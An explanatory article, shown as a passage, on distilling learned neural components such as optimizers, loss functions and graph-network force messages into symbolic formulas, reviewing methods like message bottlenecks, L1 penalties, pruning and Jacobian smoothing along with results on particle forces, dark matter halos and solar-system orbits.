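# Distilling learned neural components into symbolic formulas

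## Learned components and the formulas meant to replace them

Symbolic distillation replaces a trained neural network, or one part of it, with a short equation or program that gives nearly the same outputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training by repeated correction on data. An engineer can read every parameter of even a small network and still have almost no idea what the function does, whereas an equation with six symbols takes a few seconds to understand.

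The networks people try to distil are often learned components, the parts of a larger system that use a trained network where a designer would once have written a rule by hand. Optimizers, loss functions and physical laws are the usual examples.

### What goes in and what comes out

An optimizer is the rule that changes a model's parameters during training. Its main input is the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the model's error grows as that parameter grows. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. The version with momentum first averages the new gradient with the old ones:

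$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha m$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $m$ the running average, $\theta$ the parameter and $\alpha$ the step size. If the average was 1.0 and the new gradient is 2.0, the average becomes 1.1. With a step size of 0.01, the parameter then falls by 0.011.

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) replaces such a rule with a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. For each parameter, the network takes in the current gradient and its own memory and outputs the change to make. Meta-training runs this optimizer on many tasks and adjusts it to minimize the sum of the errors along the way, so nobody has to choose a constant such as the 0.9 by hand.

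In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) describe and build on a later design by Metz and colleagues. Its network has 197 parameters and takes 39 numbers as input for each parameter it updates, including the gradient, the parameter's value and running averages over several time spans. It outputs a direction and a magnitude, which together determine the update. Learned optimizers have also become more practical. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained theirs on tiny images in 4.5 GPU-hours, then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes a larger learned optimizer, with 37,389 parameters, that was meta-trained on four small networks and then tested on language and vision models not used in meta-training.

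A loss function computes the number that training minimizes. For a classifier, the standard hand-written choice is cross-entropy, $-\sum_j y_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$ and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The loss is 0.22 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1.

One learned counterpart comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards. Learned policy optimisation (LPO), as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe it, takes in seven combinations of two quantities. The ratio $r$ compares the new probability of an action with the old one, and the advantage $A$ estimates how much better than expected the action turned out. The network puts out a single non-negative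 number, a penalty inside the loss that discourages sudden changes of behaviour. The hand-written rule for the same job belongs to a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO):

$$\text{ReLU}\big((r - \text{clip}(r, 1\pm\epsilon))\,A\big)$$

Clipping limits the ratio $r$ to within $\epsilon$ of 1, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $A = 2$, a ratio of 1.5 gives a penalty of 0.6 and a ratio of 1.1 gives none.

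Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies, $Gm_1m_2/r^2$, from their masses and the distance between them. A body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained a graph network with the same structure. One part takes in the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers, called the message. The model sums the messages that reach each particle, and another part turns that sum into an acceleration. A message doesn't have to be a force, and in the standard version it has 100 components, while a force in a plane has two.

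### A formula as a tree

Ordinary regression starts from a form, such as $y = ax + b$, and finds $a$ and $b$. Symbolic regression searches for the form and the constants together, and Schmidt and Lipson (2009) distinguish it from older methods this way in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. The review *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) gives an example with two inputs $q_1$ and $q_2$, a distance $r$ and a force $F$. If the inputs are electric charges, the search has to find both that $F$ is proportional to $q_1q_2/r^2$ and the constant in front. Readers can then see from the formula how each variable affects the force. For example, doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

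Search programs commonly store a formula as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The product of two masses over the squared distance looks like this:

```
          ÷
        /   \
       ×     square
      / \       |
    m₁   m₂     r
```

The tree has six nodes (division, multiplication, square, $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$), so the formula has a complexity of six. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, makes this count the default in PySR, an open-source search program. The count depends on which operators the search can use. Without a "square" operator, the search must write $r \times r$, which takes three nodes instead of two and raises the formula's complexity to seven. Cranmer lets users set their own weights because a function common in particle physics may look bizarre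 to someone who studies fluids. A complexity of 12 may therefore mean different things in different papers. A search usually returns a Pareto front, which lists the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity.

In machine learning, distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In symbolic distillation, the student is a formula. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) records a component's inputs and outputs while the network runs and passes them to PySR. Some components have memory or branches that are hard to express in a single equation. For these, program synthesis can automatically construct a program that reproduces given examples or meets a specification.

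### Distilling a network or searching directly

One could also search for the formula directly, without first training a network, and score each candidate by how well the whole system works with it. But scoring takes a lot of computation, because judging one candidate optimizer requires training a model with it. Goldie and colleagues note that the search that found the optimizer Lion went through 30,000 functions in a single run, even though it started from hand-written optimizers. In reinforcement learning, every evaluation also needs a simulated environment. And because each candidate program performs a different computation, a graphics processor cannot easily run many side by side.

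*Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) first uses meta-training to find a good rule in the form of a network, where gradients make the search efficient, and then uses symbolic regression to find a formula that approximates the network. Each candidate formula is scored by its error on a stored table of the network's inputs and outputs, which is quick to compute. Goldie and colleagues generate the inputs synthetically, so this fitting step needs no further simulation.

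Distillation takes little compute for people who already have a teacher, but training one can take a lot. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that meta-training VeLO, an earlier general-purpose learned optimizer, would take one of Google's TPU chips 4,000 months. Distillation also fits the formula to the teacher, including its mistakes, while a direct search scores formulas on the actual objective. Saving compute is a weaker argument for distillation now than it was in 2022, because language models have made direct search more efficient. According to Goldie and colleagues, searches in which a language model proposes the candidates usually evaluate tens of them instead of thousands.

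Physics models are somewhat different, because the alternative there is to fit a formula directly to the measurements. The network helps by breaking a large problem into parts, each small enough for its own formula search.

### Why people distil

One reason to replace a learned component with a formula is to save time and memory. Zheng and colleagues point out that a recurrent optimizer has to store hidden states, which grow with the size of the model it trains and which a formula can do without. How much this saves depends on the design. The 197-parameter optimizer, for example, uses most of its memory for running averages, and a formula that relies on the same averages would need that memory too.

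People also hope that a formula will behave better on new tasks. Cranmer and colleagues observe that networks built from the common ReLU units extrapolate linearly beyond the range of their training data, whereas a formula like $1/r^2$ remains curved. This helps if the formula is correct, but a wrong formula can be just as inaccurate as the network.

The theory behind PPO and LPO offers guarantees only if the penalty is never negative, is zero when the new behaviour equals the old, and has zero slope at that point. A reader can check whether a short formula meets these conditions with a little calculus. A network has to be designed to meet them, so LPO's network leaves out the constant (bias) terms and passes its output through a ReLU.

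The last reason is to understand what the network learned, which places the strictest requirements on the formula. Any formula that works is enough for somebody who wants a faster optimizer, but understanding also requires one that people can read. Tan and colleagues take their standard from physics, where $F = ma$ deliberately leaves out drag and relativity because the extra terms would add little accuracy and make the law harder to read.

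### Three tests of success

A formula can be tested for fidelity, task performance or mechanism. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another, so it matters which ones a formula has passed. Fidelity is how closely the formula's outputs match the teacher's. Task performance is how well the whole system does its job with the formula in the teacher's place. Mechanism is whether the formula describes the computation that produces the behaviour, either inside the network or in the physical system that the network models.

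Even when one network is distilled into another, a closer copy can perform worse. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a student image classifier to copy a teacher of identical design, so a perfect copy was possible in principle. With little data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it was not a perfect copy. As the researchers added data, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. When the teacher was a stronger ensemble of three networks, the student's accuracy rose slightly with agreement, so the relation between the two depends on how much better the teacher is to begin with.

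Agreement is also easy to misread. Stanton and colleagues point out that two classifiers with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if they are unrelated. They therefore compare each student with one distilled from an unrelated teacher. Only the agreement beyond that baseline is evidence of copying.

A formula with high fidelity can also perform poorly, especially if it replaces a component that runs repeatedly. Suppose a formula for an optimizer errs by 0.0001 per step, always in the same direction. It would score very well when tested on single steps. But over 50,000 steps, if nothing corrects it, the error adds up to 5, about 50 times the size of a parameter that should be near 0.1.

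Matching outputs cannot establish that a formula and a learned component share a mechanism. When Schmidt and Lipson removed cosine from the functions available to their program, the search produced $\sin(\theta + \pi/2)$ instead, a harmless substitution because the two are equal. Tan and colleagues cite a more worrying case, in which Vafa and colleagues studied networks that predicted planetary motion accurately. The force laws fitted to those predictions changed from sample to sample and were not Newton's.

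Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, similarly report that language model students that scored well did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps. They measured this by word overlap between written explanations, which is crude, and a written explanation may not reflect what happens inside the network. Conversely, a force law with the right form but a badly fitted constant captures the mechanism and fails on both fidelity and performance.

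### From pendulums to networks

Researchers used computers to search for equations long before learned optimizers existed. BACON, a program by Langley, Bradshaw, Żytkow and Simon, rediscovered the forms of well-known scientific laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences in numerical data (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). Genetic algorithms, which vary and recombine formulas and keep the better ones, later allowed searches over a much wider range of forms.

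Schmidt and Lipson used such an algorithm to search for conservation laws in the recorded motion of real carts on an air track and real single and double pendulums. A conserved quantity stays constant, but so do infinitely many useless expressions, such as $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x$. They therefore scored each candidate law by comparing how pairs of variables changed together in the data with how they should change if the law held. For each system the program returned about ten equations of different sizes, and the researchers chose among them by hand. Finding the double pendulum's energy law took 30 to 40 hours of computing, or 7 to 8 hours when the search began with terms from simpler systems.

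They wrote that the algorithm had done this without prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disagreed in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They showed that, for systems with more than one moving coordinate, the score in the published supplement gives every candidate the same value. They argued that the version that probably produced the results has a consequence of Hamilton's equations or of Newton's second law built into it, so the score already contained some of the physics. *Science* rejected their comment, but the algebra is short and correct.

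Ten years later, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) fitted equations to the message function of a trained network rather than to measurements. Cranmer and colleagues extended the method the following year, still using Eureqa, the search program that grew out of Schmidt and Lipson's work. Zheng and colleagues applied it to optimizers in 2022, and SymTorch now offers it for components of any network written in PyTorch, a common programming library. In the physics work, however, the search could find a force law in the messages only because the researchers had first designed and trained the network to keep those messages small.

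## Training the network so that its parts can be written as formulas

Most functions inside a trained network have no short formula, so a search for one will fail however long it runs. Whether a short formula exists depends on which part of the network researchers choose to distil and how they train the network so that this part is simple. Physics is a good place to study both choices because researchers usually know the true law and can compare it with the formula the search returns.

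The best part to distil has few inputs, few outputs and a single job. The positions, masses and charges of eight particles in three dimensions make 40 numbers, and a formula for one particle's acceleration could depend on any of them. The force between two particles depends on at most eight: two masses, two charges, three coordinates of displacement and the distance. Symbolic searches slow down sharply with every extra input, so the force is much easier to distil. But a network trained to predict accelerations doesn't necessarily contain a part that computes forces. Tan and colleagues warn that a network may spread one relationship over several parts unless its design prevents this, leaving none of those parts with a sensible formula of its own.

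### One large search or two small ones

Cranmer and colleagues built their graph network from two separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 300 units. The edge function computes the messages, and the node function uses their sum and the receiving particle's own properties to compute an acceleration. Training adjusts both networks at once and uses only the simulated accelerations as targets, so nothing in the data labels a message as a force.

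The reason for splitting the network is the size of the search. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of a single number $z$ that depends on a series of 100 measurements $x_1, \dots, x_{100}$ through two nested functions:

$$z = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{100} g(x_j)\Big)$$

Suppose there are a billion candidate formulas for $f$ and a billion for $g$. The data contain $x$ and $z$ but not the values of $g$, so a search can't score a formula for $g$ without also choosing one for $f$. That makes $10^9 \times 10^9 = 10^{18}$ pairs to test. In a trained network with the same structure, the inner part's output for each $x_j$ and the outer part's output for the sum can both be recorded. Each function then has its own table of inputs and outputs and can be searched for separately, which reduces the total to $2 \times 10^9$ formulas. At a million candidates a second, the joint search would take about 32,000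 years and the two separate searches 33 minutes in total.

Real search programs try only a small sample of the possible formulas, so the true saving is hard to calculate. But Cranmer and colleagues tested the alternative by giving Eureqa the raw data for six particles under a $1/r^2$ force and letting it run until it stopped improving. Its formula for the horizontal acceleration of particle 2 combined the vertical position of particle 4 with the horizontal positions of particles 1 and 6. The formula contained no masses or distances, and it fitted badly.

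Separate searches work only if the network's inner function is simple, and accurate predictions don't guarantee that. Suppose the true force is $F$ and each message has two components. The network could send $F + h$ in the first and $h$ in the second, where $h$ is an arbitrarily complicated function. The node function subtracts one total from the other, $h$ cancels, and the predictions are perfect. But a search on either component would have to find a formula for $h$. The standard network's 100 components allow many such encodings.

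### Keeping the messages small

Cranmer and colleagues therefore compared the standard network with three that limit the messages. The bottleneck version gives each message exactly as many components as the space has dimensions, two or three. The L1 version keeps all 100 but adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error in the accelerations} + 0.01 \times \text{average size of a message}$$

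The size of a message is the sum of the absolute values of its components. A component that doesn't improve the predictions still adds to the loss, so training shrinks it towards zero. The full loss also includes a very small penalty on the network's weights. The fourth version, called KL after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds random noise to every component and penalizes each one that differs from pure noise.

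There is a mathematical reason to expect forces in a small message. Ignore mass for the moment, so that the node function $N$ should output the total force on a particle with properties $v$. If the network is always right, the following holds for messages $e_1, e_2, \dots$ and the corresponding forces $f_1, f_2, \dots$:

$$N(v,\; e_1 + e_2 + \dots) = f_1 + f_2 + \dots$$

If it is also right when the particle has only one neighbour, then $N(v, e_1) = f_1$, and likewise for every other message. Substituting this into the first equation gives

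$$N(v,\; e_1 + e_2) = N(v, e_1) + N(v, e_2)$$

For each $v$, a continuous function with this property must multiply the message by a fixed matrix. If messages and forces have the same number of components, and different messages always give different forces, that matrix has an inverse. Each message is then the true force multiplied by the inverse, so each of the message's components is a weighted sum of the force's components. In the example with $h$, the messages had more components than the force, so the matrix had no inverse and the argument didn't apply.

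The argument assumes perfect predictions for any number of particles, but the real networks made errors and were trained on systems of four or eight. When the number of particles is fixed, a message can also contain a constant, because the node function can subtract the total. Cranmer and colleagues allow for such a constant when they judge the formulas. The matrix can also depend on the receiving particle. Tan and colleagues point out that the edge function may divide by the receiver's mass and send accelerations, so that the node function only passes on the sum. Many of the recovered gravity formulas do omit the receiver's mass, so they are correct as accelerations but would be wrong if read as forces.

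### Which laws came out

To test the prediction, Cranmer and colleagues took the most active message components and fitted each with a weighted sum of the true force components. They measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always guessing the average. Separately, they ran a symbolic search on the messages. In the table, a tick means the search recovered the force law.

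| Simulated force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| $1/r$, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| $1/r$, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| $1/r^2$, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 |
| $1/r^2$, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
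| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

The search succeeded in all eight cases with the bottleneck, six with L1, four with KL and none with the standard network. An engineer could not have told which network was worth distilling from predictive accuracy alone. On the two-dimensional $1/r$ force, the standard, bottleneck and L1 networks had similar test errors (0.077, 0.069 and 0.079), but the force was absent from the standard network's messages and fitted those of the other two perfectly.

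The L1 network's failure on charges is odd, since the law has the same $1/r^2$ form as gravity and the network predicted about as well as the others. Cranmer and colleagues don't explain it. The messages may have carried the sender's electric field, which the node function then multiplied by the receiver's charge. All charges in the simulations are $+1$ or $-1$, so such a message would barely correlate with the force. But the field also has a short formula, which the search should have found.

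One of the recovered formulas comes from the L1 network trained on springs in two dimensions. Apart from rounding and a small constant, it factors into two brackets:

$$(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)\Big(1 - \frac{1}{r}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the displacements between the two particles. The first bracket is a weighted sum of the two directions, as the argument predicts, and the second is zero at a distance of 1, the natural length of the simulated springs. The search also used an "if" operator to recover a force that acts only beyond a distance of 2.

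Failed formulas can look as simple as correct ones. For springs in three dimensions, one search on the KL network returned $0.57\,\Delta y + 0.32\,\Delta z$, which is shorter than the correct law but omits the natural length, so the spring would always pull. The table still marks this case as a success. Cranmer and colleagues found the failed formula with Eureqa but used PySR for the count, so the outcome can depend on the search as well as the network. For the $1/r$ force, the standard network gave a formula that jumped between two values depending on the sign of $\Delta z$.

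The searches also had some help. Cranmer and colleagues supplied displacements and distance ready-made, although the edge function itself receives raw positions.

Penalties are unnecessary if the design limits each message to one number. Cranmer and colleagues also built a network that predicts a system's total energy as a sum of one term per particle and one per pair, then differentiates that sum to get the motion. Because energy is a single number, each pair's message has one component. From the charge simulations, the search recovered a pair energy of $0.0019\,q_1q_2/r$, which is the correct form, plus terms that don't affect the motion. The L1 network had failed on this same force.

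### Pruning instead of penalizing

A bottleneck requires someone to know the right number of message components in advance. Tan and colleagues try to avoid this by pruning. Their network starts with 100 components. As training proceeds, they run 10,240 sample inputs through the edge function and set the components that vary least to zero. Pruning ends 65% of the way through training, so the network has time to adapt to its smaller messages.

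They tested it on four two-dimensional systems with two messages each. They judged that the search found the correct form for all eight messages with both the pruned and the bottleneck networks, for six with L1, and for four each with KL and the standard network. The standard network did better than in 2020, although three of its four successes lacked one of the two directions. Pruning reduced accuracy only slightly. The pruned network's test error was 23.77 for the $1/r^2$ force, against 25.25 with the bottleneck, and 0.23 for springs, against 0.16.

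A formula can be marked successful despite small errors. One successful formula for charges has $(r + 0.036)\,r^2$ in the denominator where the true law has $r^3$. The extra constant makes the force about 3% too weak at a distance of 1 and about 26% too weak at a distance of 0.1.

Tan and colleagues' claim that pruning doesn't require prior knowledge of the system's dimensions is only partly true, because the user still chooses how many dimensions to keep. In SymTorch's *Pruning Demo*, for example, the set-up command includes a target of two dimensions, down from 32. A user who doesn't know the right number can try several and compare the errors, but this is also possible with a bottleneck. The L1 penalty comes closer to determining the number automatically, since it can leave any number of components active.

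### A formula nobody knew

Recovering known laws can't show that the method works on unknown ones, because the researchers know when to stop and which answer to accept. Cranmer and colleagues therefore applied it to dark matter, the invisible material that makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and gathers in clumps called halos. They used a simulation with 215,854 halos and tried to predict each one's overdensity, a measure of the density around it on which 0 means the average and 1 means twice the average.

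Here nobody knew how many components a message should have. The L1 network used one: its values had a standard deviation of about 0.01, while each of the other 99 stayed below 0.00000001. A search on the edge function and another on the node function gave a formula for the overdensity of halo $i$:

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, d_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

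$M$ is a halo's mass, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos, and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are constants that the researchers refitted to the original data. The formula's average error was 0.0882. Their hand-made formula, which adds up the mass within 20 distance units and scales it according to the halo's own mass, had an error of 0.121, and guessing the same value for every halo gave 0.421.

Although they look different, the new formula and the hand-made one both add up mass inside a sphere. In the new formula, the fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, so a neighbour's influence drops almost like a step as distance increases. Compared with the distance at which a neighbour has half its full weight, a neighbour 20% closer has 99% of it and one 20% further away has about 2%. The new formula's radius is fitted to the data. The formula also gives every neighbour a fixed amount of weight in addition to its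 mass, and divides by a term that grows with the halo's own mass. It has seven fitted constants, while the hand-made formula has three. Some of the improvement may come from the extra constants rather than the formula's form, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The hand-made formula was also not a strong baseline, since the researchers wrote it themselves from a known scaling argument.

A second formula used only positions and velocities, which astronomers can observe more directly than masses. It had nearly the same structure as the first, with relative speed in place of mass. Its error was 0.120, about the same as that of the hand-made formula that used masses.

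Cranmer and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos, those with an overdensity above 1. The search returned a formula of the same form. They fitted its constants to the remaining halos and tested both the network and the formula on the ones they had withheld:

| | Error on the training halos | Error on the withheld dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
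| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on halos like those in its training data. On the dense halos, the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by 10%. This is good evidence that a distilled formula can work better out of distribution than the network it came from, though the evidence comes from one simulation and one way of withholding data. The result also gives little indication of which part of the method helped, since a formula of this form might have done as well on the dense halos even if someone had found it without a network.

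### Real orbits

The particle experiments used simulated data in which every mass was known. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the solar system and withheld the masses. They took the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's Horizons service at half-hour intervals, using 30 years of data for training and three for validation. Horizons computes positions by fitting equations of motion to observations, so these data are cleaner than telescope measurements and already obey the law the researchers were trying to recover.

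The network computes a message for each of the 465 pairs of bodies. To get a body's acceleration, it divides the sum of that body's messages by a number specific to the body. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network, and since acceleration equals force divided by mass, they come to act as masses. The Sun's number is fixed at 1, because otherwise the network could double every mass and every force and make the same predictions.

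After training, the network's accelerations had an error of about 0.2%. Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on 500 samples of the message function. They allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and supplied the distance as an extra input. The program tried more than a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and size was Newton's law:

$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

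The vector $\vec r$ has length $r$, so the force falls off as $1/r^2$.

The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. The network had learned to predict only half an hour ahead, and its small errors accumulated until its orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months. Lemos and colleagues attribute the formula's advantage to its simplicity. A short formula can follow the regular part of a large network's output but not its irregular errors, so the formula matched the network less closely and predicted the orbits better.

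The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits were as good as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The largest errors were for bodies that barely affect any other, such as the small moons Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid, so no method could recover their masses accurately from these orbits.

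Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second law into the network through division by mass, and his third law by making the two messages in each pair equal and opposite. They used only relative positions, rotated the whole system at random during training, and gave messages three components. The network then had to learn only how the force depends on two masses and a distance. Hillar and Sommer had objected that some of the physics Schmidt and Lipson's score was supposed to find was hidden in the score itself. Lemos and colleagues, by contrast, list their assumptions and say that the result was possible only because of them.

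### Building in more of the physics

Even the shape of the graph network is an assumption about nature, because its messages pass between pairs. In some systems three particles interact in a way that no sum over pairs can reproduce. Kalabalık, Çağlar and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, studied one such case, the Axilrod–Teller energy of three neutral atoms:

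$$V = \frac{\nu}{a^3 b^3 c^3}\,\big(1 + 3\cos A \cos B \cos C\big)$$

The atoms form a triangle with angles $A$, $B$ and $C$ and sides $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $\nu$ sets the strength of the interaction. The atoms repel one another when the triangle is nearly equilateral and attract one another when they lie nearly in a straight line.

Kalabalık and colleagues wrote the kinetic energy by hand and trained a network to supply only the potential energy, given the three distances and the cosines of the three angles. The distances alone determine the triangle, so the cosines add no information, but they appear in the formula. The training data contained accelerations but no energies, with extra samples where the three-body effect is strongest. Symbolic regression on the trained network then returned the whole expression, including the value of $\nu$.

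Results were worse when the researchers added the ordinary force between pairs of atoms, which is much stronger than the three-body force. When the three-body term had the strength found in a real noble gas, the network's error in the pair force hid it. A formula search can recover only what the network has learned accurately, so the term became recoverable when the researchers amplified it or supplied the pair force exactly.

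Tan and colleagues went further and gave the network the governing equation itself. A physics-informed network has a training loss that penalizes it for violating a known differential equation, as well as for missing the data points. They trained such networks on ten data points each for three textbook systems, sampled each trained network at 5,000 points, and ran PySR on the result:

| System | True solution | Recovered formula |
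|---|---|---|
| Heat in a bar | $\sin(3.142x)\,e^{-1.974t}$ | $\sin(3.144x)\,e^{-1.981t}$ |
| Travelling wave | $\sin(3.142x)\cos(2.105t)$ | $\sin(3.147x)\cos(2.105t)$ |
| Damped oscillator | $1.005\,e^{-2t}\cos(19.90t - 0.100)$ | $e^{-2.000t}\cos(19.625t)$ |

The first two formulas are almost exact. The third has the right damping but a slightly low frequency, and it lacks the small shift of 0.100. An ordinary network with the same architecture, trained on the same ten points, predicted much worse, so the equation supplied information that was missing from the data.

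These experiments recover solutions to equations, not the equations themselves. The network received the heat and wave equations with one constant unknown in each, and the oscillator equation with all its constants. This can still be useful, because many equations that scientists trust have solutions that nobody has written down. The recovered heat formula also gave a slightly better estimate of the unknown constant (0.201) than the network did (0.196). The true value is 0.200.

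Other researchers have used small messages in simulations of continuous materials and fields, where the nodes are points or cells in space instead of particles. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies an L1 penalty and PySR to recover the rule by which a simulation updates each cell from its neighbours. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) restricts messages to one or two components, partly to filter out noise. A review, *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), attributes the success with orbits to the similarity between messages and forces, which are both vectors that add up. It is less obvious where to look for a formula in a learned component that doesn't sum contributions.

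The training choices don't have to be specific to one law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that shortening the history a transformer could use was enough to change whether it learned forces or fitted ellipses.

### Smoother teachers

For many datasets, such as house prices or the strength of concrete, nobody has a theory of how to divide the network into parts. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2025), in *Teaching the Teacher*, first tried distilling such networks whole, with poor results. On the strength of concrete, the teacher network reached an $R^2$ of 0.84 on test data and the formula only 0.10. On Californian house prices, the figures were 0.77 and 0.37. They argue that ordinary networks are too irregular for short formulas to fit, because the output can rise and fall sharply between nearby inputs in ways that hardly affect accuracy.

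Their remedy is to penalize steepness during training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{average of } \lVert J \rVert^2$$

The Jacobian $J$ lists how fast the output changes with each input, and the penalty $\lVert J \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of those rates. If the output rises by 3 per unit of one input and falls by 1 per unit of another, the penalty at that point is $9 + 1 = 10$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight smoothness gets relative to accuracy. A network can reduce the penalty with little loss of accuracy by removing bumps that don't help it predict.

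In the first tests, on five datasets, the formula for concrete improved from 0.10 to 0.60 with no loss in the teacher's accuracy, although training took about ten times as long. Dhar and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 120%, but nearly all of that comes from concrete, which improved by 515%. The other four improved by 21% on average, and one of them, wine quality, didn't improve at all. The comparison also favours the new method, because it compares one result from the ordinary teacher with the new method's best result across several values of $\lambda$.

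A larger version of the study, with 20 datasets and 50 trials on each, is more convincing. It also tests a second method, Lipschitz regularization, which limits the network's steepness everywhere instead of penalizing it at the data points. The Jacobian penalty raised the formula's average $R^2$ on all 20 datasets. The median gain was small, about 0.03, but three datasets gained more than 0.2, including one on football players, where $R^2$ rose from 0.11 to 0.33. The Lipschitz method helped slightly less but needs less computation when there are many inputs. In this version, the smoother teachers did lose some accuracy, and they lost more as $\lambda$ increased.

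Even after smoothing, many of the formulas were poor. The one for Brazilian house prices went from an $R^2$ of 0.01 to 0.04, which is useless for prediction. Part of the problem may be the search, since Dhar and colleagues used gplearn, a basic program, with only four arithmetic operators and ten rounds of evolution. They repeated the experiment with PySR only on the Californian house prices, where smoother teachers again gave better formulas.

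Smoothness is also an imperfect proxy for having a short formula. The function $y = 10x$ has a simple formula, but its penalty is 100 everywhere, while $y = 0.1\sin(10x)$ oscillates and its penalty never exceeds 1. A large $\lambda$ therefore flattens steep but simple relationships along with irregular ones, which may be one reason the best value of $\lambda$ differs so much between datasets. Dhar and colleagues suggest trying a penalty on second derivatives, which would be zero for any straight line, however steep.

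## Searching for the formula

A formula search starts from a table of the teacher's inputs and outputs. When a component has several outputs, SymTorch runs a separate search for each.

### Filling the table

Researchers can record the rows from real runs, or they can make up inputs and run the teacher on them. Recorded rows contain the inputs the teacher receives in actual use, but they include few examples of rare situations. A learned optimizer may receive a sudden large gradient only a few times in a run, so a formula can get all of those cases wrong and still have a low average error. Recorded inputs are also often correlated. If the gradient $g$ and its running average $m$ are nearly equal in most rows, then $2g$, $2m$ and $g + m$ fit almost equally well, and researchers can't tell from the table which one the teacher computes.

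Made-up inputs avoid both problems, because the researcher can vary each input separately and include as many extreme cases as needed. But many of the combinations will never occur in real use. The network wasn't trained on them, so its outputs for them may be close to arbitrary, and a short formula that has to fit those outputs will fit the realistic ones less well.

To explain a network's behaviour near one input, Tan and colleagues combine the nearest real data points with random points scattered around that input, and weight the two groups separately. The resulting formula is meant to hold only in that neighbourhood.

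The range of the inputs can determine which formulas the search can tell apart. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for formula searches, gives the example of $x^2$ and $x^2 + \log x$. At $x = 2$ they equal 4 and 4.69. At $x = 100$ they differ by only 0.05%, so a little noise would hide the logarithm in a table with only large values of $x$.

The number of rows usually matters less than their coverage. On 40 physics formulas, PySR recovered 96.5% from five samples per input variable and all of them from 80. The number matters even less in distillation, because the teacher can supply as many rows as needed without measurement noise.

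### Variables, scales and operators

The next choice is which columns to give the search. PySR can narrow them down by fitting many small decision trees to the data and keeping the inputs that matter most to the trees' predictions. This carries the same risk as using recorded data, since it may drop an input that matters only in rare cases.

Adding a column to the table can also help. In a plane, the distance $r$ between two particles is $\sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2}$, which takes six nodes even with a "square" operator, but only one if the table has a column for $r$.

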